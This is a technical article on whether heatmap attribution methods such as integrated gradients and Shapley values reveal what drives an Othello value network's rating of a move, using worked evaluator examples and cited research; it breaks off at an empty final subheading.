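# Do highlighted squares drive a value network's judgement? Testing heatmap explanations of moves in Othello and other board games

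## What a value network computes and what a heatmap claims

A value network is a neural network that takes a position in a board game and returns one number, the value output, which estimates how the game will end for one of the players. Game-playing programs use these networks to compare moves. The number comes with no explanation, so people who want to understand it often draw a heatmap, which colours each square of the board by a score for its importance to the output. A heatmap is also called a saliency map, and a square's score is called its attribution.

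Heatmaps are hard to interpret in Othello because every move adds one disc and flips at least one other, and a heatmap of a move can highlight exactly the discs that were just flipped. Those discs may not be the reason for the network's judgement, since discs flip on every move, good or bad, and a square can change whenever the value changes without causing that change. As of October 2026, no published study appears to test flipped-square heatmaps on an Othello value network. The nearest work, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), draws saliency maps for Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves but doesn't estimate who will win.

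### One move and everything it changes

Black and White play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters a to h name the columns from the left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from the top. The game opens with black discs on d5 and e4, white discs on d4 and e5, and Black to move. Rose (2005), in *Othello*, a strategy book by a former world champion, uses f5 as the example of a first move. The new disc on f5 and the black disc on d5 enclose the white disc on e5 between them, so e5 turns black. Here f5 is the placed disc, e5 the flipped disc and d5 the anchor disc. (Players use "anchor" differently, for edge discs that the opponent cannot easily eliminate.)

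An enclosed line can run in any of eight directions and can hold several opposing discs, as long as it has no gap. One placed disc can also close several lines at once. *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (Jaśkowski, 2014) shows a position where White's move to e3 turns over d3, d4 and e4, each in a different direction. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to turn every enclosed disc, even if they would rather leave it. A player who cannot flip anything passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

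So flipping e5 is part of playing f5 rather than a separate action, and the move changes much else. Black goes from two discs to four and White from two to one. The number of empty squares drops from 60 to 59, and the turn passes to White. The legal moves change for both sides. White could have played c5, d6, e3 or f4 on the opening board, and can now play d6, f4 or f6. Black loses the option of e6 and gains a possible move at c3.

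A move can also change access to the corners, and this often matters most, because no later move can flip a disc in a corner. In one of Rose's examples, White has just played g7, diagonally next to the empty corner h8. Black plays b5, on the other side of the board, and flips e5. That disc can now anchor a move to h8, White cannot flip it back, and Black takes the corner next turn. A good player would agree that the flipped disc is important, but only because of a corner three squares away. In a contrasting example, White, a novice, plays a3 because it flips seven discs. Black answers a2, and White's only legal move is then b2, which gives up the corner a1.

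### How the network rates a move

Training usually starts from finished games. Each position *s* receives a label *z* for the result, for example +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the squared error small:

$$L = \text{average of } (V(s) - z)^2 .$$

Every position in a game has that game's result as its label, from the appropriate player's side. The label doesn't indicate which move earned the result, let alone which square. Neighbouring positions also look much alike. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the value network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, overfitted on full games because of this, so DeepMind generated 30 million distinct positions through self-play (games of the program against itself). *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how the successor program, AlphaGo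 Zero, kept the squared error and added a second output for move probabilities, with its own term in the loss.

Some value networks have other training targets. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained value networks for Othello and several other games on the network's own current estimate of the best value one move ahead. Yamana's *Egaroucid Technical Explanation* describes an Othello engine that learns to predict the final difference in discs. Yamana also tried a small neural network with 128 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units; its average error was about 5.4 discs, against about 3.5 for the engine's tables of disc patterns. Such a network estimates the margin, which a square can affect even when the winner is not in doubt.

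To rate a move, a program makes the move on an internal board and evaluates the resulting position. Boige and colleagues express every value from the side of the player to move, so after Black plays f5 the network returns the position's value for White, and Black's value is the negative of that. With no further lookahead, Black plays the move *a* that maximises $-V(s_a)$, where $s_a$ is the position after *a* (if the game is over, the actual result replaces the network's value). The network receives only the board, with no input marking the move just played or the discs it flipped.

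The board's encoding also matters. In *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017) gave their move predictors two grids of zeros and ones, one for the discs of the player to move and one for the opponent's. In a value network with the same format, the grids swap every turn. After Black opens with f5, the discs on d4, d5 and e4 all switch grids. The disc on e5 stays in the opponent's grid, because it was white when Black was to move and is black now that White is to move. The flipped square is therefore the only occupied square whose input has not changed.

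### Three quantities under one picture

A heatmap meant to explain why a value network rates f5 highly could be explaining any of three numbers. Here *v* is the value output from the side of the player who made the move, whoever moves next. The heatmap may explain the value after the move, $v(s_a)$; the change from before the move, $v(s_a) - v(s)$; or the gap to another move *b*, $v(s_a) - v(s_b)$. The network rates the move above *b* when this gap is positive.

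A very simple evaluation function makes the difference visible. Jaśkowski prints the weights of a hand-made Othello player that researchers often use as a standard opponent. It gives each square a fixed weight, adds the weights of the black discs and subtracts those of the white ones. For f5, with Black's alternative d3 as the comparison, arithmetic with his weights gives:

| Square | Part in the move f5 | Weight | Value after f5 | Change from before | Gap to d3 |
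|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | placed disc | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| e5 | flipped disc | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| d5 | anchor disc | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| e4 | other black disc | 0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| d4 | white disc | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.02 |
| d3 | empty | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

The flipped disc accounts for a quarter of the value after the move and half of the change. It is as bright as any other square in the gap column, even though the gap is zero because the two moves are mirror images. The anchor disc contributes nothing to the change, although Black could not have played f5 without it.

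Boige and colleagues define the optimal value of a position as the best that the player to move can get from the positions that follow. If later results are not discounted, a best move leaves the true value for that player unchanged, and any other move lowers it. So when a network's estimate for the mover rises after a move, the network has revised an imperfect estimate, and a heatmap of the rise shows that revision. The change in the estimate from before the move to after it also depends on whose turn it is. If a network adds a constant *c* for whoever is to move, the change includes −2*c* that belongs to no square. This term cancels when we compare two moves that both hand the turn to the opponent.

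Chess heatmap tools already make the user choose which output to explain. lczerolens' guide *Visualise Heatmaps* draws one map for a network's value output and another for the output that scores a particular move, and tdhook's *Chess Value Saliency* has separate maps for win, draw and loss. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced the heatmap method SARFA, shows maps for the three best moves in a chess position, and the pawn on g7 is highlighted only in the map for the queen move that protects it.

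### Six ways to score a square

Let *x* be the list of numbers that encodes the board and $x_i$ the entry for square *i*. With two grids, each square has two entries, and one usually adds their scores. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, which supplies the content to substitute for a square's own, such as an empty square or whatever stood there before the move.

The gradient is the slope of the output at the present board, i.e. how fast *V* would change if the number on square *i* moved a tiny amount:

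$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the number on the square, so an entry of zero scores zero:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}$$

Occlusion replaces the square's content with the baseline and records how much the output drops:

$$V(x) - V(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) traces the technique to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a small grey square across a picture and tracked an image classifier's score for the correct class.

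Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a straight path from the baseline board to the actual one:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial V\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $V(x) - V(x')$, a property called completeness. The path runs through boards with fractions of discs on them.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is the average effect of switching square *i* from baseline to actual content, over all orders in which the squares could be switched:

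$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\Big[V(x_{T\cup\{i\}}) - V(x_T)\Big]$$

Here *U* is the set of all *n* squares, and $x_T$ is the board with actual content on the squares in *T* and baseline content elsewhere. The sum has an enormous number of terms when the baseline is an empty board and many discs are in play. If the baseline is instead the board before the move, only the placed and flipped squares differ, so four boards are enough for f5 if the player to move is held fixed.

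Grad-CAM works on an inner layer of the network. It weights each feature map $h^k$ in that layer by its average gradient, and adds the weighted maps together:

$$M_i = \sum_k a_k h_i^k, \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_j \frac{\partial V}{\partial h_j^k}$$

The original version then sets negative scores to zero, which on a game board hides whatever counts against the player. In the networks of Liskowski and colleagues, each unit also takes in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of the layer below, so after four layers a unit over e5 can draw on the entire board. So a bright e5 in a Grad-CAM map of that layer does not necessarily reflect the disc on e5.

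These formulas agree on simple functions but differ on others. Suppose the output is $x_1 x_2$, with both squares at 0 in the baseline and 1 on the actual board, so that the value rises by 1 only when both changes are present. The gradient, gradient times input and occlusion give each square 1, for a total of 2, although the value rises by only 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each square ½. For $x_1 x_2^2$, which has the same value as $x_1 x_2$ on all four boards, the Shapley value still gives ½ each, while integrated gradients give ⅓ and ⅔, only because they use fractional discs. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

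### Three meanings of "this square matters"

Someone who points at a bright square may mean that the side holding it tends to win, a claim that game records alone can support. They may instead mean that the square affects the network's output, so that *V* would change if the square's content changed and the rest of the board stayed the same. Or they may mean that the square affects the true result, so that the same change would alter the outcome if both players made no mistakes from there on.

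The true result of a position is harder to find than the network's output, but not always impossible. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), a preprint, reports a computational proof that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw. This is a weak solution, meaning that it gives the result of the opening position and a strategy from there, but not the result of every possible position. Late in the game, however, Yamana says that a personal computer can work out the last 30 moves exactly in between a few seconds and about ten seconds. So in the second half of a game, one can change the colour of a single disc and compare the effect on the network's output with the effect on the exact result.

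A square can easily be associated with a network's output without affecting it. Suppose a network's value depends only on who holds the corner h8. Under the rules of Othello, whenever Black takes that corner, at least one neighbouring disc turns black too. Over thousands of games, flips of g7 will therefore be correlated with jumps in the value, even though the network makes no use of g7. The capture of the corner is a confounder, a third factor that makes the highlighted square and the value change together. To find out how g7 affects the value, one has to intervene by changing g7 back to white, leaving h8 black, and running the network again. For this network, the output will not change.

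*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) expresses the distinction in the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If $X_1$ is one input and *Y* the output, $E[Y \mid X_1 = x_1]$ is the average output among cases where $X_1$ happens to equal $x_1$. In those cases, the other inputs can also differ from their usual pattern. $E[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)]$ is the average output after someone sets $X_1$ to $x_1$ and lets the other inputs vary as they normally would. In Othello, the move is a common cause of all the changed squares, so the two averages should differ.

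### Why knowing every weight does not settle it

Anyone with a trained value network's file can read every weight and compute the output for any board. It may therefore seem odd to speak of causes at all, as if the network's workings were unknown.

Janzing and colleagues give an example in which the function is fully known but its explanation still depends on a choice. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ ignores its second input, and in the data the two inputs are always equal, half the time both 0 and half the time both 1. Shapley values depend on how one fills in a missing input. Using values typical for the remaining inputs gives $x_2$ a score of ¼ when both inputs are 1, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Filling in the missing input without regard to the others gives $x_2$ a score of 0. The two scores answer different questions, and the Shapley formula doesn't determine which one the user had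 in mind. Similarly, a value network's weights fix its output for every board, but an explanation compares boards, and someone must choose which boards to compare.

Researchers disagree about whether the score of ¼ is a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some want to credit an input that carries information about the outcome through its relation to other inputs, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the function never uses. Janzing and colleagues have the stronger position on whether flipped discs drive a value output, because that claim is about what the network computes. They treat the inputs as causes of the output and say that this requires no further causal knowledge about the world outside the computer. Sarpong and Commey are more sceptical and call most attributions associational unless one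 makes assumptions about how the data arose. Their caution is justified when someone uses a heatmap to make a claim about what wins at Othello. It has less force against a direct edit to the input, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

Changing e5 back to white after Black plays f5, and leaving every other square alone, gives a five-disc board that no legal game can produce, because Black could not have played f5 without flipping e5. The network still returns a value for this board.

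## Why flipped squares light up: the arithmetic of heatmaps

Part of the brightness of flipped discs comes from the heatmap formulas, whatever the network has learned. The size of that part depends on which board the user chooses as the baseline and which numbers they use to represent a black disc, a white disc and an empty square.

### Unchanged squares score exactly zero

A natural way to explain a move is to use the board before the move as the baseline and the board after it as the input. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope for square *i* by $x_i - x'_i$. If the move didn't change the square, this difference is zero, so the score is zero however steep the slope. Every term in the square's Shapley average is also zero, because switching the square from its baseline content to its actual content changes nothing. Occlusion with the same baseline gives zero for the same reason.

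By completeness, the attributions of the placed and flipped discs then add up to the whole change in value. After Black opens with f5, these discs occupy two of the 64 squares. If the brightest square in a thousand such maps were always a placed or flipped disc, we would learn nothing about the trained network from that, because a network with random weights would produce the same result.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this behaviour as an advantage. Their example is a person whom a bank has refused a loan. An explanation is more useful to that person if it covers only what they can change, such as a missing school diploma, and leaves out their age. A baseline with the same age as the applicant gives such an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi add that someone has to choose the baseline and keep its effect in mind when reading the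 scores. The loan applicant has good reasons to set age aside, but a person who wants to know whether flipped discs drive a value output has no such reason to set aside the anchor disc or the corners, which the pre-move baseline excludes anyway.

An input can therefore score zero either because it never affects the output or because it matches the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi list a requirement, called Dummy, that an input that never affects the output must score zero. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline both meet it, but they can also give a zero to an input that affects the output a great deal, if that input matches the baseline.

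*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline for which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. The scores then divide up the output itself. The board before a move seldom meets this condition, so a map drawn against it divides up only the change in output and doesn't explain the value the position already had. An empty board would come closer to meeting it, but then every disc on the board can receive a score, and the method no longer favours discs that have just flipped over those that have been there for twenty moves.

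### A bad move to b2

The hand-weighted piece counter that Jaśkowski prints is small enough to show all this in figures, once it has one invented addition. Its weights are 1 for a corner, −0.25 for b2 and g7, 0.05 for c3 and f6, and 0.01 for d4 and e5. The weight of b2 is negative because a disc there often gives the opponent the corner at a1. The addition makes that danger explicit by subtracting 0.60 whenever the opponent can take a1 on the next turn. From the mover's side, the value is

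$$v = \sum_i w_i x_i - 0.60\,P ,$$

where $x_i$ is +1 for the mover's discs, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square, and *P* is 1 if a1 is open to the opponent and 0 otherwise.

All the relevant squares lie on the long diagonal from a1 to h8. The mover holds f6, the opponent holds c3, d4, e5, g7 and h8, and a1 and b2 are empty. The value is −0.77, mostly because the opponent has a corner.

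The mover plays b2. The new disc and the anchor disc on f6 enclose c3, d4 and e5, which all flip. The opponent can now take a1, since the mover's discs run unbroken from b2 to f6 and end at the opponent's disc on g7. The value falls to −1.48, a change of −0.71. The table gives the Shapley values for this change, with the board before the move as the baseline. The last two columns show the effect on *v* of editing a single square after the move.

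| Square | Before the move | After the move | Shapley value | Effect of emptying it | Effect of changing its colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b2 | empty | mover | −0.85 | +0.85 | +1.10 |
| c3 | opponent | mover | +0.10 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| d4 | opponent | mover | +0.02 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| e5 | opponent | mover | +0.02 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| f6 | mover | mover | 0 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| g7 | opponent | opponent | 0 | +0.35 | −0.50 |
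| h8 | opponent | opponent | 0 | +1.00 | +2.00 |

The score of b2 is its weight, −0.25, plus the entire penalty of −0.60. The flipped discs receive none of the penalty, even though the opponent's line to a1 runs through all of them. Computing the Shapley values involves boards on which b2 is in place but only some of the three discs have flipped. If c3 is still the opponent's, it is the anchor for a move to a1. If c3 has flipped and d4 has not, d4 is the anchor, and so on. The corner is open on all these boards, so flipping c3, d4 or e5 never opens or closes it. Each flipped disc therefore scores only twice its own weight, because a disc on c3 that was worth −0.05 to the mover becomes worth +0.05. That gives +0.10 for c3 and +0.02 each for d4 and e5. The four scores add up to −0.71, as completeness requires.

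The disc on g7 scores zero because it was the opponent's both before and after the move, but it also lets the opponent take a1. If g7 is emptied, the mover loses the 0.25 they got from an opposing disc on a bad square and gains 0.60 because the opponent no longer has an anchor, a net effect of +0.35. If g7 is given to the mover instead, its contribution goes from +0.25 to −0.25. The 0.60 penalty stays because the mover's line now runs on to g7 and the opponent's disc on h8 closes it, so the net effect is −0.50. The disc on h8 also scores zero, but it has the largest effects in the table.

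The figures for emptying a flipped disc differ greatly from its Shapley value. Emptying d4 raises the value by 0.59 because a gap in the line protects the corner, whereas turning d4 back to the opponent's colour lowers it by 0.02. The effects of emptying also cannot be added together. Emptying both c3 and d4 raises the value by 0.54, less than emptying either alone, because one gap is enough to protect the corner. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found the same sensitivity in photographs. When they covered parts of an image with grey patches, the map concentrated on the main subject only if the patches were large.

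Filling in missing squares with typical values, as in the version of the Shapley value that credited Janzing and colleagues' unused input, would brighten the flipped discs merely because they changed at the same time as b2. Suppose the comparison set contains only two boards, the one before b2 and the one after. Their average value is −1.125. Seeing any changed square is enough to identify the later board, so the expected value drops to −1.48. The first changed square in the order takes the full drop of 0.355, so b2, c3, d4 and e5 get −0.089 each when averaged over all orders. The three flipped discs now appear to have hurt the mover as much as b2 did. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in medical data on 442 people with diabetes. Their linear model used three of its ten inputs, but the conditional version gave scores to the other seven too.

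*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the opposite complaint, that Shapley values, integrated gradients and plain gradients all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. But a model can still make good use of such a variable. An Othello network might use the number of empty squares to correct for how long the game has lasted, although that number alone doesn't indicate who is ahead. A score for empty squares would then correctly describe what drives the value output.

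### How the code for a disc changes the picture

When the two colours are coded +1 and −1, flipping a disc changes the input by 2, while placing one on an empty square changes it by 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by this change, so a flipped disc scores twice as much as a placed disc with the same average slope. This doubling is right for the piece counter, because a flip takes a point from one side and gives it to the other. The next table shows how much of a square's weight *w* each method assigns for the piece counter without the invented penalty. In the third row, the codes are 2 for the mover, 0 for the opponent and 1 for an empty square.

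| Method | Placed disc | Flipped disc | Mover's other discs | Opponent's discs | Empty squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, codes +1, −1, 0 | *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| Gradient times input, codes +1, −1, 0 | *w* | *w* | *w* | −*w* | 0 |
| Gradient times input, codes 2, 0, 1 | 2*w* | 2*w* | 2*w* | 0 | *w* |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline before the move | *w* | 2*w* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
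| The same, but colours swap codes every turn | *w* | 0 | 2*w* | −2*w* | 0 |

Only the fourth row makes flipped discs stand out. This evaluator's gradient consists of its weights, so it is the same for every position. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local method because it describes the effect of tiny changes to the current input, and they use "global" for methods that measure an input's effect against a baseline. The gradient can also miss an input's effect where the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 raised the output. Likewise, if a value output had levelled off near +1, the gradient would be almost zero for the discs that won the game.

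Gradient times input gives empty squares zero under the usual codes of +1 for the player's discs, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for empty, but this depends on the choice of codes. Jaśkowski's pattern tables use 0 for white, 1 for empty and 2 for black. The tables only use these numbers to look up entries, but one could feed them to a network, with 2 for the player's discs and 0 for the opponent's, and adjust its constants so that its outputs stay the same. In the b2 position, the empty corner a1 would then go from 0 to +1.00, and the opponent's corner h8 from −1.00 to 0. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains that gradient times input is a first-order approximation of the output around a baseline of all zeros. That baseline is an empty board under the usual codes, but a board full of the opponent's discs under the new ones.

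Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the constants in the first layer. The two networks gave identical outputs, with 98.3% of digits correct, and identical gradients. Their maps from gradient times input differed, as did those from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline. The integrated gradients maps matched when the baseline was a black image, because black shifted with the other pixel values. But when the researchers added a chequered pattern to the inputs instead of a constant, and again corrected for it inside the network, the pattern appeared in the maps from this baseline too.

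A pre-move baseline avoids this problem because changing the codes changes both boards in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi call the general property affine scale invariance. For example, the scores should be the same whether a model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both have this property, provided that one converts the baseline along with the input. So the bright flipped discs in the fourth row of the table come from the choice of baseline, not from the choice of +1 and −1 over 2 and 0.

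The last row of the table applies to networks that always receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, like those of Boige and colleagues. As with the opening move f5, only the flipped discs keep their code when the turn passes. If we compare the two boards exactly as such a network received them, the flipped discs score zero and all the untouched discs light up. These scores also fail to explain the change in value, because the output is a value for the mover before the move and for the opponent afterwards. With their signs reversed, the scores add up to the mover's value after the move plus the mover's value before it.

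The remedy is to encode both boards from the same side, but the network then evaluates the old board as if the opponent were to move, which can give a different value from the one the mover had. Swapping colours is not a rare design. Jaśkowski compared players that keep one code per colour with players that turn all the discs over when they play White, and those that turned the discs over played better.

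Most neural networks for board games use separate grids of zeros and ones instead of a single signed number. With one grid for each side's discs, a flip changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, while a placement changes only one. If one adds the scores of a square's entries, the piece counter again gives a flipped disc 2*w*, so separate grids don't remove the doubling. According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero's input for Go has 17 grids because it includes eight moves of history. An Othello network of this kind could detect which discs had just flipped by comparing the latest board with the one before. A flip several moves ago could also change the network's input on a square, so a square that the current move left alone might not score zero.

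A third grid that marks empty squares allows gradient times input to score them, but it also makes the scores partly arbitrary. Let *o*, *p* and *e* be a square's entries for an own disc, an opposing disc and no disc, so that exactly one of them is 1. For any number *c*, adding $c\,(o + p + e - 1)$ to the network's output changes nothing on real boards, where the term is zero, but it raises all three slopes and the square's score by *c*. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* describes the same freedom in networks that read DNA, where four entries mark the four letters. Training only constrains such a network on inputs where the entries sum to 1, and its behaviour elsewhere appears as noise in the gradients. Subtracting the average of a square's slopes from each of them removes this noise. Integrated gradients are unaffected by it if the baseline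 is a real board, because the changes in a square's three entries between the baseline and the board being explained sum to zero.

### Squares that hold half a disc

Integrated gradients have a related problem, whichever real board is used as the baseline. The path from baseline to input passes through fractional disc values. If discs are coded +1 and −1, a disc halfway through a flip has the value 0, which is the code for an empty square.

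A shorter version of the b2 position is enough to show the effect. Let the mover hold d4 and the opponent c3 and e5, so that playing b2 flips only c3. Write *b* for the entry on b2 (0 when empty, 1 when the mover holds it) and *c* for the entry on c3. The opponent can take a1 if the mover is on b2 and c3 holds a disc of either colour, so the penalty is $0.60\,b c^2$. This is correct for every whole-disc board in question. Along the path, $b = \alpha$ and $c = 2\alpha - 1$, and the two squares' shares of the penalty are

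$$\int_0^1 (2\alpha - 1)^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad 2\int_0^1 2\alpha(2\alpha - 1)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With the weights included, b2 scores −0.45 and c3 scores −0.30, while their Shapley values are −0.85 and +0.10. The flipped disc on c3 is slightly helpful by its Shapley value but clearly harmful by this score, because the penalty fades out in the first half of the path as c3 "empties" and returns in the second half.

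With two grids, one can write the same penalty as $0.60\,b\,(o + p)$, where *o* and *p* are the entries for the mover's and the opponent's disc on c3. Halfway through the flip, both are ½ and their sum is still 1, so integrated gradients agree with the Shapley values. But $0.60\,b\,(o - p)^2$ gives the same penalty on every real board, and the scores are then −0.45 and −0.30 again. A trained network could compute either formula or something in between, and nobody could tell which from its play.

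Sundararajan and Najmi take the opposite view for photographs, arguing that integrated gradients with a black baseline pass through darker copies of the same picture, while the Shapley value produces stranger mixtures of black and original pixels. In Othello, the Shapley value at least uses only whole discs, although some of its boards could not arise in a legal game, so it is the safer of the two for dividing a move's effect among the changed squares.

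### What the scores cannot settle

Suppose a second evaluator used a cruder rule, subtracting 0.60 whenever the mover has a disc on b2, whether or not the opponent can reach a1. In the original b2 position, the two evaluators give the same values to the board before the move, the board after it and all 14 boards in between that the Shapley formula uses. Their Shapley values are therefore identical (−0.85, +0.10, +0.02 and +0.02). But emptying g7 after the move raises the original evaluator's value by 0.35 and lowers the cruder one's by 0.25. The heatmap cannot show which evaluator's rule depends on the line to the corner.

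*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and co-authors, proves a general result of this type for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if adding two networks' outputs together also adds their scores. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. In the theorem, a user tries to answer a question about how the model behaves near a given input from the scores alone, such as whether the output would rise if one feature of that input increased a little. Two rates measure the user's success: how often they answer yes when yes is right, and how often they answer no when no is right. In the worst case over the models that the theorem allows, the two rates add up to no more than 1, which the user could match by tossing a coin.

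The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a function that adds up separate contributions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$ For such a function, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give input *j* the score

$$f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j).$$

This number depends only on the function's values at two points, the actual input and the baseline. We can bend $f_j$ upwards or downwards near $x_j$ and compensate further away, so that the score stays the same. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near $x_j$ and have the same scores, so any rule for inferring this behaviour from the scores gives the wrong answer for one of them.

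The result needs three assumptions. The class of models must be rich enough to contain both functions, and according to the paper, neural networks easily satisfy this. The baseline must put weight outside the neighbourhood in question, since otherwise there would be no room to compensate. The inputs must also vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. An Othello square has only three possible contents, so the theorems don't carry over directly to questions about whole-disc boards. For an additive evaluator, the score of a flipped disc gives the exact effect of turning it back, but not the effect of emptying the square. The zero on an unchanged square gives no information about either alternative. The theorems show that scores can mislead, but not that they do so for any particular trained network.

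*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) questions how much the theorems prove, arguing that simple scores naturally fail to capture very complicated functions. It presents its own impossibility result for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. Its description of Bilodeau and co-authors' result is a little unfair, because the bent function in the proof sketch above is hardly complicated. The paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones, which suits Othello because the discs that a move changes form a natural group. Any complete method with the pre-move baseline gives the group b2, c3, d4 and e5 a total of −0.71, however it treats half-discs. But the total doesn't show how much of the score belongs to the flipped discs and how much to the placed one, which is the question here.

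The theorems don't apply to a direct test, because it infers nothing from scores. To test whether emptying g7 changes the value, one evaluates the board with the disc on g7 and again without it. The original evaluator gives −1.48 and −1.13. Bilodeau and co-authors also recommend direct tests. They advise stating the task precisely, and show that running the model repeatedly can then do better at it than many elaborate attribution methods. Two evaluations give the exact answer for one edit to one board, but a question about a whole range of inputs requires sampling, and confidence grows with the number of evaluations.

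The Shapley values in the b2 example are averages of such comparisons, so they directly measure how much the value changes, on average, when a square goes from its old content to its new one. Four changed squares give only 16 boards, so we can look at all 16 values instead of the averages. Turning all three flipped discs back at once lowers the value by 0.14, whereas removing the disc on b2 and leaving the flips in place raises it by 0.85. In this position, the flips help the mover a little, and the fall in value comes entirely from the placed disc.

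## What observation shows: overlap with game events and with players' judgement

People often trust a heatmap because it highlights something they recognise, such as the discs a move has just flipped in Othello or the pieces a strong player would point to in chess. Anyone can check for such a match without editing the board, but it is harder to decide how much evidence the match provides.

A heatmap's match with the flipped discs needs a benchmark, because some matches will occur by chance. After move 32 the board holds 36 discs. If that move flipped six of them, choosing the brightest disc at random would hit a flipped one about one time in six. A map that highlighted the area around the placed disc for no good reason would do better, because every line of flipped discs starts next to it. Using the pre-move position as the baseline makes a match even more likely. Matches are therefore informative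 only if they occur more often than in the same kind of map for a network with random weights. Even a trained network that passes this check may be responding to something else that changes along with the flips.

### What else changes when many discs flip

The number of discs a move flips is related to the stage of the game, mobility (how many legal moves a player has) and the corners. The first move of a game always flips exactly one disc, and long lines become possible only as the board fills.

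Flipping many discs early in the game is often a bad sign. Since every move must enclose an opposing disc, each flip removes a disc that the player could have enclosed later and gives the opponent a new one to enclose. British Othello's *Frontiers and walls*, from an online adaptation of Rose's book, warns that flipping too many discs early can often leave a player without good moves. That player will almost certainly lose, because the opponent can force them to give up the corners. In one example, White plays g3 on move 32 to flip as many discs as possible, and Black replies f7. White then has only two legal moves, c8 and g7, and each gives up a corner.

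Late in the game, flipping many discs can be a good sign, because the player with more discs at the end wins and nobody can undo the last move. If the last move flips *k* discs, the mover's lead grows by 2*k* + 1. These flips always affect the final margin, but they affect who wins only if they change who is ahead.

Corners complicate this further. A move into a corner can flip up to 18 discs, six along each edge and six on the diagonal. British Othello's *Corners stable discs* describes taking corners as perhaps the most basic strategy in the game, so a network that responded only to corners would give high values after many such flips. But some of the flips also matter themselves, because once Black owns h8, a disc that turns black on h7 stays black until the game ends, as White can no longer enclose it from both sides.

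These relationships can hide an effect as well as create a false one. Suppose a network's value for the mover averages +0.2 after early moves with few flips and −0.2 after early moves with many, and the averages are reversed for late moves. A sample contains 100 moves with few flips, 80 of them early, and 100 moves with many flips, 80 of them late. Both groups average +0.12, so the number of flips seems irrelevant. Separating early moves from late ones shows a gap of 0.4 in each phase, in opposite directions.

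That gap wouldn't show that the flipped discs drive the value, because a network that only counted legal moves could produce the early half of the gap. Comparing moves with equal mobility and equal access to corners is a sensible next step, but it only balances the factors someone has thought to measure. It also can't separate the effect of the flips from that of the placed disc, because every legal move that flips discs also places one.

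An expert's approval of a heatmap is limited evidence that the network used the highlighted squares, since Othello strategy can explain almost any heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the flipped discs after g3, the expert can say that White flipped too many. If it highlights them on the last move, the expert can say that the player with more discs wins. Both remarks are sound, but they would be just as true if the network had ignored the flipped discs.

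### A heatmap for one move rather than the whole position

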